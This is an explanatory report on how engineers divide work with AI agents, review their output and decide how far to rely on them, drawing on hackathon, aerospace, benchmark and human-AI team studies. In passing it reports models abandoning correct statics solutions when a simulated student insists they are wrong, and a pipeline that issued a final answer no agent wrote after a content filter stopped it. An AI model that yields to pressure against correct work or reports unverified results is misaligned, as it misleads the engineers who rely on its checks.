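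Some of the weaknesses came from the order the researchers chose. The structural agent received the airflow loads, but its results didn't go back to the aerodynamics agent. Its designs weighed between 78 and 178 g, and a heavier wing has to produce more lift, so the loads should have changed with the design.

Other weaknesses came from the Chief Engineer's test plan. It compared four wing profiles in 12 simulations but never ran two profiles at the same speed and angle, so nobody can tell how much of any difference was due to the profile. The plan also listed a Reynolds number of 291,000 (a figure that combines speed, size and the properties of the air) for a 10 cm wing at 25 metres per second. In ordinary air it is about 170,000. A program that recalculated the Reynolds numbers from the plan's other columns would have found the mismatch.

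The noise agent gave all four profiles the same value at each speed, so noise did not affect the choice of profile, even though the brief specified a quiet wing. An engineer who saw a module return identical answers for different designs would have reason to check what it was calculating.

### Should the model or the engineer choose?

Shaik and Doboli (2025), in *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation*, argued that models weren't equipped for true divide-and-conquer, partly because a model typically produced its answer in a single pass and couldn't easily correct itself. That reason is much weaker now that agents run simulations, undo faulty steps and try again.

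Recent results support leaving more of the division to models. When it wasn't given names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the best-known grouping of the helicopter in all ten runs, and nobody had to write a specialised search program. Dividing the work also helped in the machine-building game when a strong model wrote the plan. A model can also compare dozens of divisions in the time an engineer needs to draw one, and can change the division when a simulation reveals a new dependency, which the fixed roles in Engineering.ai didn't allow.

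People don't always divide work well either. Roemer and Eppinger note that companies often staff teams with whoever is available and group people by function, even when other groupings would better fit the flow of information. If models keep improving, a division people fixed in advance may eventually limit what the models can do.

The argument for having an engineer decide how to divide the work is that a model's mistake may not appear until someone tests the whole system. If the model overlooks a dependency, every module can still pass its own check, and a second model may overlook it too. An engineer can review a small dependency matrix in one sitting, before anyone has built on it.

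A good division also depends on facts that the brief rarely contains. The engineer may know that a supplier is unreliable, that next year's drone will reuse the frame, or that the company can test motors but not batteries. Parnas's list of decisions likely to change consists largely of such facts. Even in the matrix studies, the models didn't have to do the hardest part, discovering what depended on what, because the four matrices that Jiang and colleagues used came from interviews with engineers. A better model could ask for this information or find it in company records, but an engineer would still have to judge whether it was complete.

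None of these studies directly compares an engineer's division with a model's on the same problem. He et al. report that each of their four modules improved the results, but that doesn't show whether a model would have chosen better ones. Massoudi and Fuge compared two ways of organising agents but didn't test a division made by engineers. They think newer models may come closer to producing usable simulations, but they still recommend keeping people involved. A direct comparison would use the same brief, model, budget and final test for both divisions, then count the working designs and missed dependencies.

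Without such a test, it makes sense to have the model draft the division and an engineer approve it. The model can fill in the matrix, give a reason for each mark and propose several ways to group the parts. It should record which way each dependency runs, because leaving out the direction did more harm than any other change Jiang and Luo tried.

The engineer should then look hardest at the empty cells. The helicopter matrix has 233 of them, too many to discuss one by one. If a simulation of the whole system exists, a program can change one value at a time, such as the battery's mass, by 10% and list every result that changes. If a result changes but its cell in the matrix is empty, that cell needs a mark. If two modules keep changing each other's results, the engineer can merge them. For the drone, that would mean sizing the battery, motors and frame together in one conventional program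 and leaving the radio and the payload mount as separate modules.

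## What does human review add, and when does it fail?

An engineer who reviews the pump bracket knows things that aren't in the brief. For example, technicians in that workshop stand on anything that will hold them, the customer asked for a light part but would accept another 50 g to get rid of a hum, and the plate supplier is usually late. A model can ask about these things, but someone who knows the workshop and the customer has to answer.

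Engineers say what a design is for, supply constraints that nobody wrote down, choose which concepts to pursue and do the physical work. Explaining the intent may matter most, since all 27 corrections that an AI reviewer made in the MarkovSim runs concerned intent. Catching a model's errors is a separate task, and people are worse at it than the phrase "human in the loop" implies.

### When ChatGPT made every decision

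*ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø et al., 2024) describes a 48-hour hackathon that researchers in Norway ran in October 2023 to test what happens when people do only the physical work. Six teams of two each built a free-standing device to fire a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams were fifth-year mechanical engineering students. The sixth was a pair of new PhD students who had to follow ChatGPT's design decisions. They could ask it for clarification and report test results, but could not suggest anything. Every team had about $30, a university workshop with 3D printers and laser cutters, and one shot at the end.

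| Team | Launcher | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Students, team 3 | Air pumped into a plastic bottle and released by a valve | 37.0 m |
| ChatGPT | Spring in an aluminium tube | 14.8 m |
| Students, team 2 | Spring in an aluminium tube | 8.1 m |
| Students, team 1 | Compressed air in an old fire extinguisher | 6.6 m |
| Students, team 4 | Elastic bands launching a paper aeroplane with the dart inside | 5.1 m |
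| Students, team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.1 m |

The second-place finish is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each team had a single shot and cold weather spoiled the rubbery parts of two student designs. The people who built ChatGPT's design also had a year more training than the students. But the launcher worked reliably, and some of its engineering was good. When the spring bent sideways under compression, ChatGPT correctly identified buckling and told the team to put the spring inside a tube.

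ChatGPT's worst decisions were about which concept to pursue. Its first choice was air pressure, which also powered the winning launcher. It dropped the idea as soon as the team reported a broken pump and a coupling that didn't fit, although the workshop had the machines to make another coupling. It then stayed with the spring for too long. The range levelled off at about 12 m, but ChatGPT kept proposing refinements until the organisers had the team ask for a different concept. The elastic-band launcher that followed reached 10 m but fired crookedly, and with little time left the team went back to the spring.

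It also added complexity with a battery-powered motor that wound in a fishing line to pull out the firing pin, which a person could have pulled by hand. One student team did the same, possibly after seeing it. The instructions were often vague, so the team needed 18 exchanges to get a first prototype ready for testing. ChatGPT also repeatedly failed to account for the team having only two members.

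The two builders recognised some of these ideas as bad and could have improved the design, but they were under orders not to. They told the organisers that they were embarrassed by what they were making and frustrated that they couldn't tell the other teams whose ideas they were.

Ege and colleagues don't recommend running a project this way. They advise using a model to generate a wide range of early ideas and having people decide which to keep. They also suggest regularly giving the model test results, using structured prompts, asking explicitly for alternatives, and giving it one subsystem at a time.

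These results are dated, because the team used GPT-4, with a few prompts to GPT-3.5 when they reached the usage limit, and today's agents can keep track of much longer jobs. The people also affected the result. Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues (2024) warn in *The TrollLabs open hackathon dataset* that the builders had to interpret vague instructions, so another pair might have built something different. The advice about concepts is less dated than the ranking, because someone still has to tell a model that a printer in the corner could make the missing coupling.

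### Engineer, model and trusted software

The hackathon team had no engineering software to do its calculations and no engineer allowed to overrule the model. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have worked on an arrangement that includes both. In *A team of three*, Pradas Gómez, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2025) represent it as a "triangle of design responsibility" whose corners are the designer, conventional tools and the language model. A point in the triangle shows each one's share of a task, and the shares add up to 100%. The split might be 50% designer and 50% model for a chat in which the model suggests what the designer should do next, or 50% model and 50% tools when a model passes inputs to simulation programs with no designer involved.

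To place a task on the triangle, someone scores three things: how much of the task the designer owns, how freely the model chooses the steps, and how much of the work the model does itself instead of handing it to a tool. The researchers scored 40 papers on language models in design. The model served as just another tool in 38 of them, and it could not freely choose which engineering tools to use in any of the 40. Only one paper, an account of the hackathon, described handing the entire design to a model. The researchers also showed the triangle to engineers and other staff at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts, and the truck maker MAN. Of 54 respondents, 83% considered it useful, though they had seen only a 15-minute presentation and politeness may have influenced their answers.

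The percentages can be misleading because some decisions matter far more than others. An engineer who does 10% of the work by confirming the loads on the bracket protects the design better than one who does 50% by formatting the report.

A later study, *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), tested the arrangement on a realistic job, preparing the loads for a strength analysis of the structure at the rear of a jet engine. The agent reads the company's written procedure and adapts the incoming data, verified software does every engineering calculation, and an engineer judges the result. The engine maker's new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways.

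| What changed | What would happen in a fixed script |
|---|---|
| The file format | The script can't read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | A silent error |
| "Right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port" in the names of load points | The finite element run fails later |
| A new instruction to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04 | A silent error |

If the forces were in pounds and a script read them as newtons, every load would be about 4.4 times too small. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found all four changes and wrote a script that handled them. Of the two GKN engineers who supervised it, one approved a seven-step plan and checked the output at the end. The other, who had never worked with an agent, asked for one step at a time and inspected each result. The two engineers ended up with identical files.

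The agent then repeated the job ten times without supervision and got it right every time. Ten passes are not conclusive, because an agent that succeeds only 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90% takes 29 passes without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give both thresholds. They recommend at least ten runs before an agent goes into use, provided an engineer still reviews its work.

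The agent also had help from the task description, which stated the factor of 1.04, so the agent had to apply the factor but not discover that it was missing. While developing the system, the researchers had to write down steps that experienced engineers did from habit and the company's procedure left out. The job involved text and numbers, with no geometry or meshing. The lead researcher works for GKN. The result is good evidence that an agent can handle untidy data when people have documented the work well.

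### Does a person in the loop make the work safe?

Both GKN engineers reviewed correct output, so the study couldn't test whether they would have caught an error. Experiments with design teams come closer to testing this, though most predate language model agents.

In the best-known study, *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave teams a deep learning system to help with a design problem, then abruptly changed the problem. The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of the group's research on truss bridges, attributes the harm to overload and misplaced confidence. It also describes a vicious circle in which people often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly, this affected their self-confidence, and they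 kept relying on poor advice.

Other experiments found benefits. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams working with AI performed better, coped better with disruptions and explored more of the possible designs. Mcgee, Cagan and Mccomb tested an AI that facilitated a team's discussion and made sure every member's thoughts were heard. Teams using it produced significantly better mechanical designs. An AI that draws out what people know may carry less risk than one that gives them an answer, but these experiments differed in too many ways to show whether it does.

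The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 measured effects from 106 earlier experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks where people had to decide something. Combinations did better at creating content and in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, adds that creation tasks with generative AI looked especially promising.

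AI can help a person even when the pair does worse than the AI alone, though people sometimes misread this result as evidence that AI makes its users worse. If a person scores 70, an AI 90 and the pair 85, the person has done better with the AI's help but has lowered the AI's score. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the search covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's agents existed. The pattern is still relevant to design work. Proposing concepts for a bracket is a creation task, whereas accepting or rejecting a finished stress calculation is a decision, the kind of task on which pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone.

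A small calculation shows how review can make results worse. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 calculations right. A reviewer corrects two of the five errors but also "corrects" four answers that were already right, which leaves 93. If the model had been right only 70 times, a reviewer who was just as good would correct 12 of the 30 errors and spoil three right answers, raising the total to 79. In general, review improves accuracy only if

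(1 − p) × c > p × s

where p is the share of answers the model gets right, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. At 95% accuracy, a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors can afford to spoil only about 2% of right answers. A reviewer who was useful with last year's model can therefore do harm with this year's without changing at all.

Unlike participants in many experiments, engineers can recalculate before they overrule anything, which should keep s close to zero. The consequences of mistakes matter as well as accuracy, since an engineer who needlessly thickens a plate wastes metal, while one who misses an error may injure somebody.

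### Engineers who delivered a silent failure

Machine learning offers an example of how silent errors get past skilled people. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) covers the job of turning a customer's data and request into a trained AI model. Ding and Zhan worry about a training run in which every signal looks healthy but the delivered model is no better than the one it started from. Similarly, a stress analysis run with the wrong load can still produce a smooth plot.

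One test used a deliberately ambiguous request. To succeed, engineers and agents had to work out that training should use only the answer part of each example. Three cheaper agents working alone made five attempts each and delivered silent failures in two to five of them. Engineers with more than a year's experience, working with an AI coding assistant, still delivered silent failures in one in five attempts.

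Ding and Zhan also found that the two engineers made errors on 6% and 9% of the steps that required judgement, compared with 10% to 40% for four stronger agents working alone. But the engineers and those agents had different mixes of tasks, and the agents were scored on four kinds of judgement step instead of five. Ding and Zhan warn that the comparison doesn't measure how much the people contributed. The stronger agents also delivered no silent failures in 38 runs on tasks that the researchers had validated beforehand. So the study can't establish that adding an engineer to a strong agent improves the work. It does show that silent failures can still occur when experienced engineers use a good tool.

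An independent test did catch the runs that had learned nothing. Before accepting any model, the operator of the service tested it on data that nobody had used for training, and all of those runs failed, whether an agent or an engineer had done the work.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is a related effect in which seeing an answer first pulls a person's own estimate towards it. An engineer who sees 2 MPa on the screen starts looking for reasons why the stress might be low, while one who had to estimate it first would start from the 10 kg pump.

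People who review agents' work also have a lot of material to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that does tasks on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The tasks weren't engineering tasks, but engineers will recognize the errors. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. The agent had recorded its steps, but several people found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

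In the second study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A simulation script with one wrong number in it can look just as reasonable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less the operator knows about what is going on when the system fails. With agents, a reviewer spends the day approving steps, most of which are fine. Attention drops, approvals become automatic, and the skills needed to spot an unusual error fade from lack of use.

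Human review may also create a feedback loop, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, which makes the next reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
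- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but an explanation can itself be wrong or act as an anchor, and no display cures fatigue.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approvals of tired people is a poor way to get there.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that presents no new experiment. The evidence it cites on fading skills comes from areas such as essay writing, software development and older kinds of automation. A much better test would be a study that followed design engineers for several years, with some reviewing agents' work and others doing the calculations themselves.

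Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect agents to take over dexterity, meaning familiarity with file formats and software commands, and don't regret the loss. Judgement about whether a result makes physical sense has to stay with the engineer. But engineers have acquired much of their judgement through the routine work that agents now do. Someone who has approved stress plots for two years without calculating a stress may no longer find 2 MPa strange. The second GKN engineer did learn the task while supervising it step by step, which is encouraging, but that is one person on one job. The researchers also worry that supervision will be exhausting, as some software engineers already report.

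### Remedies and their evidence

An engineer's easiest defence against anchoring is to **write down an expected range before opening the result**. For the thinned bracket, a hand formula might give a stress between 10 and 40 MPa, a range that includes the correct 20 but is well above the mistaken 2. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing in advance like this, partly because it leaves a record that someone can examine later. They also mention early evidence that people may like a system less when it reduces their overreliance, so engineers under time pressure will be tempted to skip the prediction. None of the studies here tested the method on engineering calculations.

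A rough prediction catches only large errors. It would have exposed the unconverted units in the jet engine data but not the missing factor of 1.04, because no engineer can guess a load to within 4%.

To catch that error, the engineer needs to calculate one value independently, following it from the original data to the output. If the engine maker gives a force of 1,000 pounds in the affected direction, the processed file should contain 1,000 × 4.448 × 1.04, or about 4,626 newtons. If it contains 4,448, the correction is missing. If it contains 1,000, both the correction and the unit conversion are missing. This check takes a minute and tests for both silent errors.

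An independent calculation has to start from the brief or the customer's data, not from the model's input file. Ding and Zhan's acceptance test is the best evidence for independent checks, because it caught failures that engineers had missed. But someone first had to set aside the data and decide what counted as success.

**A team can test its reviews by planting known errors in the material**, such as a load in the wrong units or a hole moved by 5 mm, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or get more training. The counts also give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and 12 genuine ones. If the genuine errors are equally hard to find, those 12 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 20 and about eight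 remain.

Genuine errors may well be harder to find than planted ones, because whoever plants an error has to think of it first. The team also needs a list of the planted errors and a program that blocks release until all of them have been removed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance rather than to improve the review.

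**Listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions may help people catch wrong answers.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people said so 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative.

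The researchers then built a display around the list and compared it with the agent's ordinary record. With the display, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance with 12 people. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

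Green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. In engineering, a tick beside "stress below 60 MPa" should come from a separate program that reads the solver's output and confirms the load, never from the agent's report. Assumptions should have no tick until the engineer has confirmed them.

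Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. In a design office, each engineer could do one complete analysis a month without AI. This is sensible, but it is unknown how much practice engineers need to preserve their judgement.

### Where to put the checkpoints

Suppose an engineer has an hour to review a bracket, and the agent asks for approval 60 times. That leaves one minute for each request. If checking the load properly takes ten minutes, the engineer will approve every step without ever doing it. With four checkpoints, the engineer has 15 minutes for each, enough to recalculate the load and check something else.

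Judicious oversight means having people look where they could find an error that programs would miss and that would change the design. The number of approvals doesn't measure this. For example, a hundred approvals of a bracket's correct mesh settings add nothing if nobody has asked whether technicians will stand on it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to free up attention. The team decides in advance what the agent may do without asking. Programs check whatever needs no judgement. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it all at once, so the reviewer can see how the changes fit together. It stops for explicit approval before any step with serious consequences. For the bracket, that could mean four checkpoints.

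| Checkpoint | What programs check first | What the engineer examines |
|---|---|---|
| The brief, before modelling starts | Units, missing values, contradictions | What the part is for, and loads that nobody wrote down |
| The choice of concept | Fit with the bolt holes, estimated weight | Which concepts to keep, and why the model dropped the others |
| The first complete analysis | Mesh quality, total force, limits in the brief | The stress against a prediction, and one load recalculated from the brief |
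| The prototype, before release | Test readings against the simulation | The metal part itself: its fit, its noise, and room for a spanner |

The first two come early because the errors that make long agent runs fail tend to occur early, and a wrong purpose or a poor concept makes all the later work useless. At the second, an engineer could have asked ChatGPT why it gave up on air pressure and offered to print a coupling. The third comes at the first complete analysis, before the agent runs 50 variations with the same load. The fourth requires somebody to pick up the bracket, because a simulation can't show that the bolt heads are out of reach.

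No study here compares different numbers or positions of checkpoints on the same engineering job, so this arrangement is a starting point that a team can adjust using its own records. If reviewers at a checkpoint catch the planted errors but never find a genuine one, a program may be able to take over that checkpoint. If review times fall while the designs get more complicated and the approval rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably stopped reading, and adding another approval would make that worse.

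## How far should an engineer rely on a model?

With four checkpoints on the bracket, the engineer accepts most of the model's work without examining it. The engineer may over-rely on the model by acting on a wrong output, such as releasing the bracket because the model calculated a stress of 2 MPa when the true figure is 20 MPa. The engineer may also under-rely on it by rejecting or redoing correct output, such as spending a morning recalculating a mass that was right.

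How far an engineer should rely on a model depends on the task, because accuracy varies between tasks. In the MecEng tests, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91% of the tasks with rigid parts but completed only 65% of the machines with flexible ones. An engineer who thinks of it as "about 80% reliable" and checks everything equally will check the rigid machines too much and the flexible ones too little.

How hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to where a model will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer. The models tended to do worst on the types of question that people did best on. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, though people found them easy, while the models almost always got logical deduction right, where people made the most mistakes.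 An engineer who follows intuition might therefore recheck a model's algebra but accept its count of the bolt holes in a drawing.

Asking engineers how much they trust a model doesn't show how much they rely on it. In a survey reported by R&D World, 295 engineers who used AI named accuracy and reliability as a concern, and 199 used it for calculations or problem solving. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour instead. They found no agreed set of measures, and 20 of the studies recruited novices.

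### Counting good and bad reliance

The most informative method has a person answer alone, see the model's answer and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derived two measures from it:

- Of the person's wrong answers that met right advice, the share the person corrected. A low share means under-reliance.
- Of the person's right answers that met wrong advice, the share the person kept. A low share means over-reliance.

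Both leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model in those cases.

Suppose two engineers each work through 100 old calculations with known answers. The model is right on 80 of them, and each engineer alone is right on 70. In 55 cases the engineer and the model are both right, and in 5 both are wrong. The two engineers' results differ on the other 40, where either the engineer or the model is right, but not both.

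| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 20 of 25 (80%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Right answers kept after wrong advice | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Right at the end, including the 55 | 84 | 84 |

Both engineers get 84 right, more than the model or either engineer alone, but B does so by accepting nearly everything the model suggests. If they move to a kind of task where the model is right only half the time, and behave as before, A will get about 68 right and B about 59. Both would then do better without the model, and B would lose much more than A by using it.

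For numerical answers, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the weight of advice. If an engineer first estimates a stress of 20 MPa, sees the model's answer of 2 MPa and settles on 11 MPa, the engineer has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Compromise can be sensible for a cost estimate, but here 11 MPa is wrong whichever of the two figures was right, and the engineer should look for the cause of the tenfold difference.

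### How people behave with imperfect advice

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and gave them advice. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, people corrected 30% of their wrong answers after correct advice and kept 72% of their right answers after incorrect advice. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised the share of wrong answers corrected to 39%, while the share of right answers kept stayed about the same. These people relied too little on the advice, but they were little better than chance at the task, and the advice came from a simple text classifier.

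*Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) is the closest study to engineering practice. Its 90 participants, mostly engineering students, chose the better of two jet engine brackets with help from a simulated AI. When one bracket was better, the AI picked it 71% of the time. In the first experiment, which involved a trade-off between weight and how far the bracket bent, participants typically followed the AI in only 57% of those choices. They chose correctly more often when its suggestion was wrong (83%) than when it was right (73%).

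But when the two brackets were about equally good and the suggestion was arbitrary, the same people followed it 78% of the time. They seem to have relied on the AI when the trade-off was hard to judge, which is also when its suggestion was least informative. This effect disappeared in a second experiment that added manufacturing time as a third goal. Showing an example to explain the suggestion made no detectable difference.

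Different priorities may explain some of the apparent under-reliance. Nandy and colleagues gave every goal equal weight, but participants often turned down a lighter bracket that bent more. The researchers also didn't record a first answer, so the two shares in the table can't be calculated from their data.

Other experiments suggest that people start by trusting a language model and stop only when they see it fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. The rate fell to 21%, no longer clearly above chance, only among people who were very confident beforehand and were told each time that the model had been wrong. An engineer gets no such feedback when an error goes unnoticed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence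 and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that even designers who got feedback tended to draw the wrong conclusions from it about the AI and about themselves.

Explanations are a weak substitute for knowing where the model fails. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A design office will probably learn more by running the 100-calculation exercise with its own engineers and showing them where the model failed, task by task.

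### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a result has a probability e of being wrong, and a check would catch the error with probability d. An error that gets through costs L more than one caught now, and the check costs c. On average the check saves e × d × L, so it pays when

e × d × L > c

If e is 5%, d is 80% and the check costs $400, then 0.05 × 0.8 × L exceeds $400 when L exceeds $10,000. The table applies this calculation to three results for the bracket, using invented losses.

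| Result | Loss if wrong | Average saving from the check | Worth $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a test plan | $200 | $8 | No |
| Plate thickness for one prototype | $3,000 | $120 | No |
| Plate thickness for 5,000 brackets | $60,000 | $2,400 | Yes |

A cheaper check changes the answer for the prototype. A program that costs $5 to run and catches only half the errors is worth running once L exceeds $200, so it makes sense to run cheap checks first. Each check also lowers the value of the next. After a check that catches 80% of errors, about 1% of results are still wrong, and a second $400 check of the same quality is worth its cost only if L exceeds about $50,000. That threshold is higher if the second check tends to miss the same errors as the first.

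Engineers also need to measure the catch probability and the rate of false alarms. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, 2026) tested models on worked solutions to statics problems, which concern forces on structures at rest. Every model found between 90% and 100% of the planted errors. But when a simulated student insisted that correct work was wrong, the models rejected correct solutions in 1.6% to 50% of cases, even though they had solved the same problems themselves. If a check wrongly flags a tenth of the good results and each false alarm costs $400 to resolve, the $10,000 threshold rises to about $11,000.

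An agent's own chance of noticing a mistake can't replace a measured d. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually had evidence of the error but did not act on it.

### When somebody could be hurt

The cost rule is not enough if a wrong bracket could let a pump fall on someone. To use it, the engineer has to put a price on the injury, and the technician who bears the risk isn't the one who saves the $400. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a guaranteed loss of $400 the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of a $4 million accident.

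A small enough e can also justify skipping any check. If someone claims that the model's strength calculation is wrong only once in a million times, then under the rule, a $400 check is worthwhile only if the accident would cost more than $500 million. The decision then depends on a probability that almost nobody can measure, as the arithmetic below shows.

A better approach is to set a limit on serious failures first and minimise cost only among the options that meet it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a limit as an option in READY, a method for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs. The limit can apply to the probability of a named severe event or to the average loss in the worst cases. For the bracket, the engineer would recalculate the load and the strength independently, and test the metal part under more than its working load, regardless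 of the cost rule. The engineer can then use the rule to decide how carefully to check the paint specification.

### Estimating the chance of an error

Published benchmarks can suggest where a model is weak, but the e in the rule depends on an office's own tasks, briefs and software. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the model on old jobs with known answers. The jobs should be typical, with the untidy briefs the office usually receives, and the model must not be able to find the old answers in the project folder. The office should count errors separately for each kind of task, and count silent errors separately from crashes.

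A small trial gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three wrong results in 60 is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. With d at 80% and a $400 check, the loss above which checking is worth the money could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $50,000. The decisions on the 5,000 brackets and the test plan are the same anywhere in that range. A loss of $15,000 falls within it, so the sensible choice there is to check while collecting more results.

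The old answers may also be wrong. Yang and Wang mention an audit that revised almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. A second, independent calculation can settle the few jobs where the model's answer differs from the old one.

An office that tests a model on solved jobs should also plant contradictions in some of the briefs, since most of them will be sound. Yang and Wang's pairs of valid and impossible problems are an example of this approach. Suppose the model gets 4% of sound briefs wrong and fails to reject 30% of flawed ones. If one brief in ten is flawed, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 6.6%. Almost half of these errors would come from flawed briefs, and a trial using only sound briefs would miss them.

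The trial also has to cover the whole system, including the software around the model. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system that answers questions using the web. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Testing the model alone would not have exposed this fault.

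### When every run agrees on the wrong answer

Running the same job several times shows how much the results vary. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that changed the names, order or layout but kept the same logic. Every model answered each question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

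| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Single-try accuracy overstates the reliability of a tool that has to work every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on consistency, though refusals account for about 4 of those points.

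These percentages are not estimates of e for engineering, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, allowed no tools, and traced about three quarters of the wrong answers to misread pictures. The pattern of errors is more useful. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs.

Running a model several times can expose its errors if it is erratic, but reveals very little about them if it is consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9% of the time. When it was wrong once, it was almost always wrong on the other three tries, though not necessarily with the same answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, went from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four.

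For the bracket, suppose the model misreads 4% of briefs the same way on every run and makes a random slip on 1% of the rest, for an error rate of about 5%. The engineer runs each job three times and accepts an answer only if all three runs agree. This removes almost all the slips, but 4.1% of the accepted answers are still wrong. If all the errors were random and independent, well under one accepted answer in a thousand would be wrong.

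Switching to a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check either. On one variant of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The models gave 11 wrong answers on the other three questions in that family combined. Agreement between models also makes people less careful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions in teams with AI help, teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, that rate rose above 10%.

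Extra runs are more useful on close variants of a question than on exact repeats. When a strong model failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one. An engineer can reorder the brief, change the units or double the load, then check that the answers change as the physics requires. If the load doubles and the stress doesn't, at least one of the runs is wrong. If the model misreads every version the same way, only a calculation from the original brief will reveal the error.

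### Using the model's stated confidence

A model can state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and an engineer could check only the low-confidence answers. To test whether this works, the team compares stated confidence with actual accuracy on solved jobs. Here are invented results for 100 of them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| 80% to 94% | 25 | 18 (72%) |
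| Below 80% | 15 | 8 (53%) |

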